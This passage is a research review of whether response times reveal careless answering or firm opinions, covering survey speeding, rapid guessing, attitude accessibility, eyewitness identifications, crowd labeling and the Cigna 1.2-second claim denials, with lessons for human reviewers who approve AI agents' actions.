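To measure how well a time limit detects carelessness, researchers need to know who was careless, so several have asked people to answer carelessly. Leiner recruited members of a German research panel and told some to imagine that they had no interest in the questions and only wanted to enter the prize draw. Others filled in the same questionnaire normally.

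In a survey about stress, Leiner's relative speed score identified 87 percent of the careless respondents and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the careful ones. The same questionnaire included a check item, a block of instructions telling people to do something unusual to show they had read it. The check item caught 99 percent of the careless respondents but also wrongly flagged 41 percent of the careful ones. An easier version caught 87 percent of the careless and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the careful. Evidently, many people who answer questions carefully don't read instructions closely.

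Other check items did better. In a survey about communication at work, three absurd statements, such as that the respondent's supervisor was born on February 30th, identified 92 percent of careless respondents, compared with about 86 percent for completion time. However, *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which some people failed to give the expected answer even after reading such an item aloud.

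Goldammer and colleagues asked some people to answer carelessly throughout a 60-item personality questionnaire, and others to do so only in the last third. The table shows how often each sign identified the careless questionnaire when it was randomly paired with a careful one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The ranges cover four studies, two with Swiss conscripts and two with online workers.

| Sign of carelessness | Careless throughout | Careless in the last third |
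|---|---|---|
| Short average response time | 85–92% | chance to 69% |
| Longest run of identical answers | chance to 70% | chance to 59% |
| Three absurd statements | 76–83% | 62–66% |
| Eight absurd statements | 98% | 89% |
| Eight items that dictate the answer | 84% | 75% |

Response time worked well for detecting people who were careless from start to finish. It worked poorly for those who began carefully, because their normal pace on the first 40 items hid their haste on the last 20. The researchers suggest that timing each item separately might have worked better. Runs of identical answers were a poor sign of carelessness throughout, perhaps because they are the most obvious thing to avoid if you don't want to be caught.

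With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of careful respondents, the eight absurd statements flagged 95 percent of people who were careless throughout and 58 percent of those who were careless only at the end. Three such statements flagged 47 percent of the fully careless in both studies that used them, but only 12 to 35 percent of the partly careless. Passing a few check items is therefore not enough to rule out carelessness.

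These detection rates may be too optimistic for natural carelessness. The instructions told Goldammer's careless groups to finish as quickly as possible, so their speed is unsurprising. A bored person who is paid by the hour or watching television has no such reason to hurry. Leiner removed people who admitted that they had not been careless enough, which left only the clearest examples. They made up 12 percent of the careless group in the stress survey and 22 percent in the survey about work. Leiner points out that most people in ordinary surveys fall somewhere between complete carelessness and painstaking accuracy.

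Two things may have made speed look like a less accurate sign of carelessness than it is. The careful groups probably included a few careless people, and flagging them counted as an error. Goldammer and colleagues also told the conscripts to avoid being caught, which many careless people would not bother to do. Still, telling participants to be fast is a serious problem in a test of whether speed reveals carelessness.

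The other difficulty is that careless people are usually a minority. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents are careless, and the limit performs as well as it did in Leiner's stress survey. It flags 87 of the 100 careless people and 54 of the 900 careful ones, so 62 percent of those flagged are careless. The stricter block of instructions would flag 99 careless people and 369 careful ones, so only 21 percent of those flagged would be careless.

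A speed cutoff can miss most of the people known to be careless. In one sample, Leiner combined 122 people who had followed an instruction to be careless with 10,580 ordinary respondents. When Leiner flagged the 122 fastest, only about 32 came from the careless group. Some of the other 90 may have been careless without being told to, but nobody could tell which.

People who deliberately invented plausible answers were even harder to find. Completion time identified about 3 percent of them in the same sample. Making up a coherent set of answers requires reading the questions first.

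### Rapid guessing and the answer key

Tests have an advantage over surveys because their questions have right answers. Many tests, such as national assessments of student learning, have no consequences for the people who take them. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, call it naive to assume that everyone tries their hardest on these tests. Some students read a question and try to solve it, while others pick an option within a second or two, a behavior researchers call rapid guessing.

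The psychologists Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong used this distinction to measure effort. They set a minimum time for each question and calculated the share of questions on which a student took at least that long. A student who did so on 45 of 60 questions would score 0.75.

The answer key provides a check on the minimum. On questions with four options, people who have not read the question should be right about 25 percent of the time. If answers below the limit are right at about that rate, the limit is probably not catching many genuine attempts. Suppose instead that 40 percent of them are right, and that students who try get 70 percent right. The share of genuine attempts among the fast answers is then

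(0.40 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.33.

A third of the supposed guesses would be real answers, so the limit should be lowered. The same reasoning put the boundary for guessing at about 300 milliseconds in the laboratory task with striped patches. The calculation is approximate, because students who answer quickly but seriously probably have easy questions and may get more than 70 percent right.

Near-chance accuracy among answers faster than the limit confirms that most of them are guesses. Slower answers can also be guesses, since a student can stare out of the window for a minute before answering. The check also requires an answer key, which in oversight means knowing which actions were faulty, as one does with planted errors.

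Effort can also change when people know they are being assessed. Kyllonen and Kell cite a pooled analysis of workplace studies in which typical performance correlated only 0.42 with best performance. A reviewer who reads every word during a certification test may therefore be much less thorough in routine work.

### Estimating carelessness without a fixed limit

Careful and careless response times overlap in surveys too, so any fixed cutoff will misclassify some people. Like Ratcliff and Kang, who studied guesses in the laboratory, Ulitzsch and colleagues fit a mixture model instead of choosing a cutoff. Their model, adapted from models of rapid guessing on tests, assumes that a person is either attentive or careless for a whole screen of questionnaire items but can switch between screens.

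In the model, an attentive person's answers depend on their attitudes. Their response times depend on how long each item takes, how fast they generally are, and how strongly they feel, since people tend to answer faster when a statement is far from their own position. A careless person's answers follow fixed proportions whatever the item is about, and their response times come from one distribution shared by all careless people. The model also assumes that careless answers are, on average, no slower than attentive ones.

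For each person and screen, the probability of carelessness follows from Bayes' rule:

P(careless) = cL₀ / (cL₀ + (1 − c)L₁).

Here c is the chance of carelessness before looking at the responses, L₀ is how probable those answers and times would be from a careless person, and L₁ is how probable they would be from an attentive one. If c is 6 percent and a single answer is 1.75 times as probable from a careless person as from an attentive one, the estimated chance of carelessness rises only to 10 percent. But if a screen has seven such answers, together they are about 50 times (1.75⁷) as probable from a careless person, and the estimate rises to 76 percent. So several answers that are each weak evidence can together make a fairly strong case, provided that the person was in the same state throughout.

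Ulitzsch and colleagues applied the model to 2,847 German students who had answered 12 items about the environment and science in an international school survey. It classified 6.3 percent of the answers as careless. The typical careless answer took 2.1 seconds. The published estimates imply that about half of careless answers took longer than two seconds and about one in six took longer than five. Attentive answers to the environmental items typically took between 2.1 and 4.1 seconds. For the last of those items, the typical attentive and careless times were the same, so response time alone could hardly have separated them.

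The researchers also tried fixed time limits, combined with checks for repeated or unusual answers. With a limit of one second per item, 64 students failed the time check; with two seconds, 401 did, about six times as many. Both limits were somewhat arbitrary, since Huang and others had proposed two seconds as an educated guess in earlier work on careless responding, and one second is half of that.

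The model can overestimate carelessness when it uses average times for a whole screen instead of times for single items. When the researchers made this change, the estimated rate of carelessness rose to between 8 and 13 percent. In simulated data where the true rate was 5 percent, the median estimate from screen averages was 9.4 percent. A log that records only when a reviewer opened and closed a batch of cases would have a similar problem. The researchers also say that the model needs more testing against independent evidence of carelessness. Until then, its estimates depend heavily on whether careless people behave as it assumes.

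### Does removing fast answers change the findings?

Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Exploring the Effects of Removing 'Too Fast' Responses and Respondents*, used data from nine online surveys to test whether removing fast answers changes the results. In some analyses they removed fast respondents, and in others only the pages those respondents had answered too fast. Either way, the overall distribution of answers hardly changed. The estimated relationships between variables moved by about one standard error on average, which is within their normal uncertainty, and only rarely by more than two. They conclude that if speeding does anything, it mostly adds random noise, which makes relationships look weaker than they are.

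Goldammer and colleagues are more concerned, citing simulations in which only 5 or 10 percent careless respondents biased the results. Leiner's preliminary analyses suggest that the effect depends largely on the questionnaire and the research question. Removing careless respondents can also introduce bias. In the German school data, students who rated themselves as better informed about environmental issues, or who enjoyed science more, were somewhat more attentive, so removing the careless students would leave a sample that slightly overstated both traits.

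The finding by Greszki and colleagues is reassuring for surveys, but much less so for oversight. A survey averages thousands of answers, so a few careless ones have little influence, especially if they err in different directions. In oversight, each approval decides whether a particular action goes ahead. If a reviewer approves the deletion of a database without reading the request, careful verdicts on nine hundred other requests will not restore it. Careless approvals also all err in the same direction, so they would not cancel out even if they were averaged.

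### A documented case: 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters relied on company documents and interviews with former officials. Cigna's PxDx system let doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

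The reporter Maya Miller explained in an OPB interview that the system compares each treatment with a list of diagnoses that justify it. It automatically approves claims that match and puts the others in a batch for denial. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, in Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor's description of signing off on those batches: "We literally click and submit." Fifty claims took about ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each.

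In 1.2 seconds, a person can read three words at 350 milliseconds per word, or five or six at the median speed for college students. Because 1.2 seconds is an average, some claims may have received proper attention, but the average limits how many. Suppose each claim had a 40-word summary, which takes 14 seconds to read at the slower speed. Even if the doctors spent no time on the other claims, they could have read at most 1.2 / 14, or about 9 percent, of the summaries. At the faster speed, a summary takes 8.6 seconds and the maximum is 14 percent. A patient's file would be far longer than 40 words.

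This inference is much safer than any about a single three-second approval. It does not depend on the doctors' skill, because even an expert has to see a case to recognise it. It also does not require comparing them with colleagues, who may have been doing the same thing.

But the denials may still have been right. According to OPB, Cigna said that the process lets it pay claims quickly and gives doctors more time for complex reviews, and that a denial should not cost patients extra if they used providers in its network. In court, the company called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In a later filing, Cigna (2025) denied both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that the company's decisions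 on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law.

A defender of the system could say that the real medical judgment took place earlier, when someone decided which diagnoses justified which treatments. If that list was sound, most of the denials might have been correct, and the doctor's click would add almost nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the insurer had promised. A sound list doesn't replace a doctor's review of each patient's case if the insurer had promised one.

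That promise was central to the first major ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In the order, issued on March 31, Judge Dale Drozd let part of a proposed class action continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that some plaintiffs could pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed all claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to try again with more facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). At that stage a court asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, so the ruling did not establish how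 the doctors had reviewed patients' cases.

The two sides in the case were still gathering evidence in August 2026. According to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. Those interviews may provide an account of what the doctors saw on their screens before they clicked, which can't be inferred from the 1.2-second average.

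## When does a quick answer show a firm opinion?

Survey researchers who look for speeding treat a very short response time as a sign that the person did not think, while researchers who study attitudes often treat it as a sign that the person had already thought about the question. *Web Survey Paradata on Response Time Outliers* (Matjašič, Vehovar and Lozar Manfreda, 2018) reviews 28 papers on web surveys and cites support for both readings. People with less stable attitudes need more time to answer, and people who mainly want to finish answer very quickly.

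### Opinions that come to mind unasked

The psychologist Russell Fazio has argued since 1982 that an attitude is a link in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (Fazio, 2007) gives the example of a link between cockroaches and "yuck". The stronger the link, the more readily the evaluation comes to mind when the person meets the object. This property is called attitude accessibility. Someone without a link has to work out an opinion on the spot, which takes longer. The time a person needs to state an opinion is therefore a rough measure of the link's strength.

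Fazio's group tested this by showing people the name of an object just before an adjective. People then pressed a key to say whether the adjective was good or bad. They did this faster when the adjective matched their opinion of the object, even though nobody had asked for that opinion. Fazio, Williams and Powell (2000) explain in *Measuring Associative Strength* that the effect was larger for objects the same person had evaluated quickly earlier. So quick answers do seem to indicate opinions that come to mind automatically.

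Stating an opinion repeatedly can make it come to mind faster. In *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, people stated their opinion on an issue zero, one, three or six times before the researchers timed their answers. The more often they had stated it, the faster they answered, and the first few statements made the most difference. Merely seeing the subject of an opinion again does not have this effect. Fazio describes experiments in which people read words such as "holiday" or "disease" aloud 40 times in a task where their opinion was of no use. Afterwards, those words brought an evaluation to mind less readily, even a day later. A reviewer who has ruled on many deletion requests will therefore probably answer the next one quickly, whether or not the early rulings were sound.

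Other psychologists doubt that people store finished opinions. Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, propose that people build an answer each time from whatever considerations come to mind. In their model, a person draws considerations from memory one at a time, each favouring yes or no. The person stops once three in a row agree and gives that answer, or stops after seven draws and goes with the majority.

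Suppose 95 percent of someone's considerations on an issue favour yes. The first three draws will agree about 86 percent of the time (0.95³ + 0.05³), so the answer is usually quick. If only 55 percent favour yes, the first three agree about 26 percent of the time. Under the model, quick answers should therefore also tend to be stable, because one-sided considerations produce both speed and stability.

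It also predicts exceptions. With a 70 to 30 split, the person gives the less favoured answer about 14 percent of the time. Among answers that stop after three draws, that falls to 0.3³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 7 percent. The quickest answers therefore still sometimes go against what the person would usually say, but about half as often as the average answer.

### Would the person give the same answer again?

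Koriat and Adiv tested their model by asking 41 psychology students at the University of Haifa the same questions seven times over two days. The students said yes or no to 50 controversial items, such as the death penalty and legalised abortion, and rated their confidence. Timing began when they clicked to show they had finished reading an item, so the response times didn't include reading.

Students took an average of 2.80 seconds to give first answers that they repeated at least three times in the next six rounds, and 4.57 seconds to give those they repeated twice or less. This is the most direct evidence that quick answers are firmer, but much of the difference came from items that a student answered identically all seven times. Without those items, the averages were 3.83 and 4.49 seconds, a gap that chance could explain. The link between confidence and repetition held up better without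 them. Students had given an average confidence of 69 out of 100 to the remaining answers they repeated at least three times and 54 to the others.

Students also repeated their first answer 94 percent of the time, so there was little instability to detect. Some may have remembered what they had said an hour earlier. Their response times fell from 2.9 seconds in the first round to 2.0 in the second, while their average confidence hardly changed. If someone had compared one student's second-round times with another's first-round times, the gap would have looked like a difference in conviction.

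Students were slower when they disagreed with most of the others, taking 3.85 seconds on average for minority answers and 2.86 for majority ones. Bassili, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, had found the same pattern earlier and attributed it to reluctance to express an unpopular view. Koriat and Adiv think that people draw on mostly the same considerations, so a minority answer tends to come from considerations that conflict and take longer to settle. On either explanation, a team that treated speed as a sign of conviction would give too little weight to its dissenters.

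Firm opinions should also survive pressure. Asking people to explain their reasons is one way to apply it, because the reasons that are easy to put into words are often unrepresentative and can pull the stated opinion toward them. In a 1993 study by Hodges and Wilson, summarised by Fazio, people who had first answered quickly changed their reported attitudes less after giving reasons than people who had answered slowly, although both groups' reasons fitted their original opinions equally well. Fazio cites several other studies in which accessible attitudes were more stable over time or more resistant to opposing information. Bassili found that response time helped to predict how easily people would change their minds, even after accounting for other measures of attitude strength. It also tended to be a better predictor than people's own reports of how important an issue was to them or how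 much they knew about it.

### Do people act on their quick answers?

The best-known evidence comes from the 1984 US presidential election. In June and July, Fazio and Williams asked shoppers at a mall to respond to recorded statements by pressing one of five buttons, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One statement said that Ronald Reagan would make a good president for the next four years. Starting the day after the election, the researchers phoned the shoppers to ask how they had voted.

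Fazio and colleagues reported that attitudes to Reagan predicted nearly 80 percent of the variation in voting among people who had answered quickly, and 44 percent among those who had answered slowly. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.89 and 0.66, so the slow answers were less informative but still useful.

Bassili found a similar pattern in telephone surveys about the 1990 Ontario election. People who quickly named the party they expected to support were more likely to vote that way. *Response Latency Versus Certainty as Indexes of the Strength of Voting Intentions* (Bassili, 1993) found that response time predicted who would depart from their stated intention better than stated certainty did. In The Vindicator's *Response time to opinion survey predicts what voter likely will do*, Bassili says people are 8 percent less likely to vote as they say for each second they pause,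 or 40 percent less likely after five seconds. That can only be a rule of thumb for short pauses, since after 13 seconds the chance would be below zero.

A later study in Germany found a much more limited effect. *Response Latencies and Attitude-Behavior Consistency in a Direct-Democratic Setting* (Meyer and Schoen, 2014) used a survey about a 2010 referendum in Bavaria on a stricter smoking ban in pubs and restaurants. Interviewers telephoned 4,000 people before the vote and 2,000 of them again afterwards. The table shows the estimated chance that a person reported voting. "Quick" and "slow" are relative to the median, after correcting for each person's usual speed.

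| Said they would vote | Slow answer | Quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 87% | 93% |
| Probably | 69% | 81% |
| Perhaps | 77% | 56% |
| Probably not | 51% | 45% |
| Definitely not | 36% | 30% |

People who answered quickly were somewhat more likely to do what they had said, although the differences in the bottom two rows are well within the margin of error. The largest difference was among people who said "perhaps". Those who said it slowly were about as likely to vote as people who said "probably", while those who said it quickly were much less likely to. The slow group also tended to rate the referendum as more important. Meyer and Schoen suggest that some people said "perhaps" quickly to get past the question, while others were torn and thinking it over. This comparison rests on only 34 quick and 95 slow answers. If it holds up, speed means different things for different answers,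 and a quick "definitely" may show conviction while a quick "perhaps" shows satisficing.

Answer speed hardly helped predict which side people took. About 80 percent of smokers opposed the ban and about 80 percent of non-smokers supported it, so nearly everyone had a simple basis for choosing. Slow answerers followed through almost as reliably as quick ones. Many oversight decisions could be like this, where a clear policy leads reviewers to the same verdict however long they take.

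The outcomes in the American and the German study were also self-reported. More than 70 percent of the Bavarian sample said they had voted, but actual turnout was 38 percent. Someone with a firm opinion might be more likely to claim they acted on it.

*In What Ways Do Accessible Attitudes Ease Decision Making?* (Barnes and Shavitt, 2023) is the most extensive attempt to reproduce this line of research, with 25 studies and 6,162 participants from a range of cultures. Making an attitude more accessible reliably sped up later decisions. It also brought people's choices closer to their attitudes in settings like those of the original experiments, but not in settings that stressed other people's preferences. Reviewers nearly always have to consider other people's preferences, because they approve actions on behalf of an employer or a user. A quick verdict may therefore come from the reviewer's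 own ready opinion when the task was to apply somebody else's.

### Slow or fast compared with what?

Some people answer every question quickly, and researchers who don't allow for this will mistake their speed for firm opinions. Baseline correction addresses this by comparing a person's time on a question with the time they usually take. Mayerl (2013), in *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys. Detecting Strong Attitudes and Response Effects*, measured usual speed with three factual questions, about religious denomination, year of birth and whether the person was vegetarian. Meyer and Schoen used 14 questions, most of them unrelated to smoking.

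The expected time also has to allow for the length of the question, unless an interviewer starts the clock only after reading it out.

In this invented example, reviewers typically answer a permission request in 2 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per word, so a 20-word request takes 4 seconds. Ana usually takes 0.7 times as long as the typical reviewer and Ben takes 1.5 times as long, so we would expect 2.8 seconds from Ana and 6 from Ben. If both answer in 4 seconds, Ana is 1.2 seconds slower than expected and Ben is 2 seconds faster. Ana may have hesitated, and Ben may have had an answer ready or skipped some of the text. For a 40-word request, the expected times are 4.2 and 9 seconds, so 4 seconds would be normal for Ana but less than half of Ben's usual time.

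Multiplying by a personal factor assumes that a generally slow person is slow to the same degree on every question. Mayerl, as well as Meyer and Schoen, avoid this assumption by fitting a straight line that predicts people's time on a question from their usual speed. They then use the residual, which is the actual time minus the predicted time. In the Bavarian survey, usual speed correlated at only 0.15 to 0.25 with time on the questions of interest, so it explained 2 to 6 percent of the variation. With data like these, Ben's factor of 1.5 would correct far too much.

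The result can also depend on which response times researchers discard as errors. Meyer and Schoen tried three rules. The most common one keeps everything within two standard deviations of the average, which on the question about turnout meant times from 0.17 to 12.6 seconds. Among people who said they would "probably not" vote, quick answers were associated with lower turnout under two of the rules and higher turnout under the third. They recommend checking any finding under several plausible rules.

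Baseline correction has a more serious weakness for oversight, because it removes constant haste along with natural quickness. If Ana usually takes 2.8 seconds because she never reads the requests, another unread approval at 2.8 seconds will look normal. The correction can show when someone departs from their habits but not whether those habits are good, so it still needs an outside standard, such as a minimum reading time.

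### Eyewitnesses: a case where the truth is known

Opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these studies rely on stability and behavior. In eyewitness research, people typically watch a staged event or meet a stranger, and later look at a lineup that may or may not include the person they saw. The researchers know who that person was, so they can compare the speed of an answer with its accuracy.

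Dunning and Perretta (2002), in *Automaticity and Eyewitness Accuracy*, proposed a cutoff of about 10 to 12 seconds, based on four such studies. Witnesses who picked someone within that time were nearly 90 percent accurate, while those who took longer were right about half the time. The explanation resembles Fazio's: a face that matches a good memory seems to stand out at once, while a witness without a good memory of the culprit has to compare the faces to find the closest match.

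*Eyewitness Identification Accuracy and Response Latency* (Weber, Brewer and colleagues, 2004) analysed data from 3,213 witnesses and confirmed that accurate identifications were faster, but it did not support a fixed 12-second limit. The time that best separated right from wrong identifications ranged from 5 to 29 seconds across experiments, and even the best limit often separated them poorly. A police force that applied the 12-second rule would have no way of knowing which limit suited its own lineups.

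Combining time with confidence predicted accuracy better than either did alone, even though confidence partly reflects speed. For *Fast and Confident* (2009), Sauerland and Sporer tested 720 passers-by whom one of ten strangers had asked for directions. Witnesses who picked someone within about six seconds and were at least 90 percent confident were highly accurate, and those who were slow and unsure were highly inaccurate. However, Sauerland and Sporer chose the time and confidence cutoffs that worked best in their own data, so accuracy would tend to be lower with new witnesses. The combination is also much less informative about the many witnesses who were quick but unsure or slow but confident.

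The 10 to 12 second rule applied only to witnesses who picked someone. In oversight, flagging a fault is the nearest equivalent to picking a face. Approving an action is more like saying the culprit is not in the lineup, which requires ruling out every face. Similarly, when radiologists made half-second judgments about mammograms, their suspicions were more trustworthy than their all-clears.

### A ready answer may not be about this case

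Most of the studies that link speed to firm opinions made it hard to answer without taking in the question. Interviewers read it aloud, Fazio and Williams played a recording, and Koriat and Adiv's students had to click to say they had finished reading. Reviewers can answer a permission dialog without reading it. The evidence that quick answers are firm therefore applies most clearly to reviewers who have read the request, and it is usually unclear whether they have.

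Even when people have heard the question, a quick yes can come from a habit of agreeing. In a German telephone survey of 2,002 people, Mayerl gave some respondents the statement "I like abstract thinking" and others the statement "I do not like abstract thinking". If people answered only according to content, about as many would agree with the first as disagree with the second. Among quick answerers, 60 percent agreed with the positive version but only 31 percent disagreed with the negative one. Among slow answerers, the difference was reversed, with 30 percent agreeing with the positive version and 47 percent disagreeing with the negative one.

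Mayerl then compared what predicted quick and slow respondents' attitudes to donating money to charity. General opinions of charities predicted the answers more strongly among quick respondents (a coefficient of 0.80, against 0.53 among slow ones), though the difference was barely statistically significant. A general tendency to agree predicted only the quick answers. Three of the four specific beliefs about what donating would achieve had a detectable effect among slow respondents, compared with one among quick respondents. So a quick answer can reflect both a real opinion and a habit of saying yes, and the opinion is more likely to be about the whole category than about the details.

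A ready opinion can make it harder for a reviewer to see the details they are supposed to check. Fazio describes experiments in which people repeatedly viewed photographs of students. Each time, some rated how attractive they found the photo, and others estimated the student's height. Later they saw the same photos mixed with digitally altered versions and had to identify which had changed. Both groups recognised the unchanged photos equally well, but people who had rehearsed an opinion made more mistakes on the altered ones, or took longer to get them right, especially when the change was small. A reviewer with a settled view of a familiar request may be similarly slow to notice that one folder name is different. Fazio also cites experiments in which objects that people felt strongly about were more likely to catch their attention. A strong opinion may therefore help a reviewer notice the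 word "delete", but still make it harder to notice what the agent is about to delete.

Accessible opinions also affect how people judge evidence. In *Biased Processing as a Function of Attitude Accessibility*, people who quickly stated their view of capital punishment were more biased by it when they evaluated information on the subject. When the researchers made some people's views more accessible by having them state those views repeatedly, accessibility again affected how much attitudes shaped judgments. A prejudice can be just as quick for the same reason. Fazio reports that for some people, seeing a Black face automatically called up a negative evaluation, even though no one had asked for their opinion.

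Suppose a reviewer trusts a backup agent and approves its requests in two seconds. One day a request names the live database instead of the old copies, and the reviewer approves that too. They would approve it again if asked the next day, and they might defend the agent to a colleague who doubted it. The approval would pass every test of a firm opinion that these studies used, but only because the reviewer has a firm opinion about the agent. It would not show conviction about the request. A better check would be to change the target in the agent's request and see whether the verdict changes.

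## Do fast labelers and content moderators make worse decisions?

Researchers have linked speed to poor labels in some tasks but not in others, and there is very little public evidence about content moderators. Labelers sort items such as tweets or images into categories, often to produce training data for AI systems. Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Both jobs involve making many short judgments a day, so they are more like approving agents' actions than questionnaires are.

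### What clicks and pauses add

The total time a worker spends on a task does not show how they spent it. Rzeszotarski and Kittur's *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011) described task fingerprinting, which records how people work as well as what they answer. A script in the web page logged every click, key press, scroll, mouse movement and switch to another window, as well as a pause whenever the worker did nothing for 200 milliseconds. The researchers used these events to calculate measures such as how long a worker waited before typing, how many different characters they typed and how often they pasted text.

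The method was tested on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for a few cents each. In one task, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words. In another, they wrote tags for images, and in a third, they read a passage and answered nine questions about it.

| Task | Submissions | What the researchers predicted from behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking nouns | 185 | Whether the score reached 80% | Right for 83% of submissions |
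| Ticking nouns | 185 | The exact score | Correlation of 0.33 |
| Tagging images | 114 | Whether the worker had cheated | Right for 93% of submissions |
| Tagging images | 114 | Two raters' opinion of the quality | Correlation of 0.59 |
| Reading comprehension | 63 | The number of correct answers | Correlation of 0.26 |

The percentages are less impressive than they look. About 63 percent of the noun submissions reached the pass mark, so predicting a pass every time would be right 63 percent of the time. Only 17 of the 114 tagging submissions were clear cheats, so predicting that nobody cheated would be right 85 percent of the time.

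In the noun task, the number of clicks was also nearly enough to predict the score. On average only 11 of the 40 words were nouns, so a worker who ticked nothing got 73 percent right, and one who ticked fewer than three boxes could not reach 80. When the researchers left out clicks and used only scrolling, mouse movement and a timing measure, their predictions were still right for 78 percent of submissions. So behavior was related to quality, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in scores.

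Adding the worker's identity raised that correlation to 0.89. The 185 submissions came from only 21 people, who tended to do similar work each time, so a person's record was far more informative than their behavior on one task. With so few workers, the behavioral model may also have partly learned the habits of these particular people, in which case it would do worse on new workers.

The timing measure was the difference between the time Mechanical Turk reported for a task and the time the worker spent on the page. Workers often accept several tasks and leave them open while they finish others. On the noun task they worked for 73 seconds on average, and the platform's figure was off by an average of 21 seconds. Similarly, if an approval log records only when a request appeared and when the reviewer answered, a reviewer who leaves a request open during a phone call and then approves it in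 one second would look careful.

The same action can also mean different things in different tasks. Workers who cheated in the tagging task typed fewer different characters and took less time. In the comprehension task, many successful workers copied their short written answer straight from the passage. Copying there often meant that the worker had found the right sentence, though it might look lazy in another task.

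Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, later applied the idea to people judging whether search results were relevant. They built three models that use behavioral traces to predict whether a label is correct and how accurate a worker is. The traces predicted quality well, and the researchers used the predictions to combine several workers' labels more accurately and to collect labels at lower cost. They expect the method to help most when each item gets only one label or when a worker has no track record. Approvals of agents' actions often meet the first condition, since a single reviewer usually decides. But a reviewer who has done the job for months has a track record, and Rzeszotarski and Kittur's results suggest that it would predict quality better than behavioral traces would.

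### Does less time mean worse labels?

In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets*, Zhao, Prosperi and colleagues (2020) paid Mechanical Turk workers ten cents to decide which of 12 tweets were about someone losing a job. Workers who finished in under 90 seconds produced significantly worse labels, but spending more than 90 seconds brought no further improvement.

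The researchers also found that clicking through the task without thinking about the content took 57 seconds on average. A worker who finishes in 90 seconds therefore has about 33 seconds for reading, or less than three seconds per tweet. At the median reading speed of American college students, that is enough time to read about 13 words of each tweet. The 90-second threshold may be little more than the point at which people have time to read the tweets.

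Time was much less useful in *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2017). The 2,039 workers rated how images made them feel, so there were no correct answers. The researchers inspected each person's ratings and flagged about 200 people whose answers seemed abnormal, for instance because they were extreme on every scale. The flagged workers were not clearly faster than everyone else. Ranking people by their average time identified flagged workers better than one standard statistical method, but far worse than the researchers' own model, which estimates each person's reliability from who agrees with whom. Of the 40 people the model rated least reliable, 38 had been flagged.

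Two features of this study could make time spent on a task look less useful than it is. The people who collected the ratings had a rule of excluding anyone who spent substantially less time than others on every task, so the most obvious cases may already have been removed. Ye and colleagues also chose their suspect raters by the pattern of their ratings, which favors a method based on ratings over one based on time.

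Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed the same three students through a whole labeling project. The students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, classified 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. They labeled a small training batch and then seven larger ones over about ten weeks.

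The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels to choose from, that means two students gave the same label to about 94 percent of tweets at the start and 68 percent at the end.

Meanwhile, the students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But their speed and agreement changed at different times, which suggests that haste did not cause the disagreement. The largest gain in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after the students' pace had levelled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they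 agreed on.

The length of runs of identical labels did change along with agreement. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students had begun labeling on autopilot.

The increase is small, though, and a change in the mix of labels could also produce it. If each label is independent of the one before, the average run length is approximately

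1 / (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)),

where the p's are the shares of the three main labels. In the finished dataset, 43 percent of tweets are neutral, 42 percent negative and 15 percent positive, which gives an average run of 1.6. A student who called 60 percent neutral, 35 percent negative and 5 percent positive would average 1.9 while considering every tweet.

The strongest predictor of agreement was whether the three students had labeled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other, 0.80 for tweets labeled further apart but within a day, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets labeled more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases similarly.

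Another possibility is that the students talked to each other. The software did not show them each other's labels, but all three labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may well have been sitting together. Their nearly perfect agreement is also surprising because the tone of the tweets was often ambiguous. The students labeled the early batches closest together in time, so it is hard to separate the effect of labeling simultaneously from that of recent training, or of a lighter workload before their end-of-term tests.

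### Why the results differ

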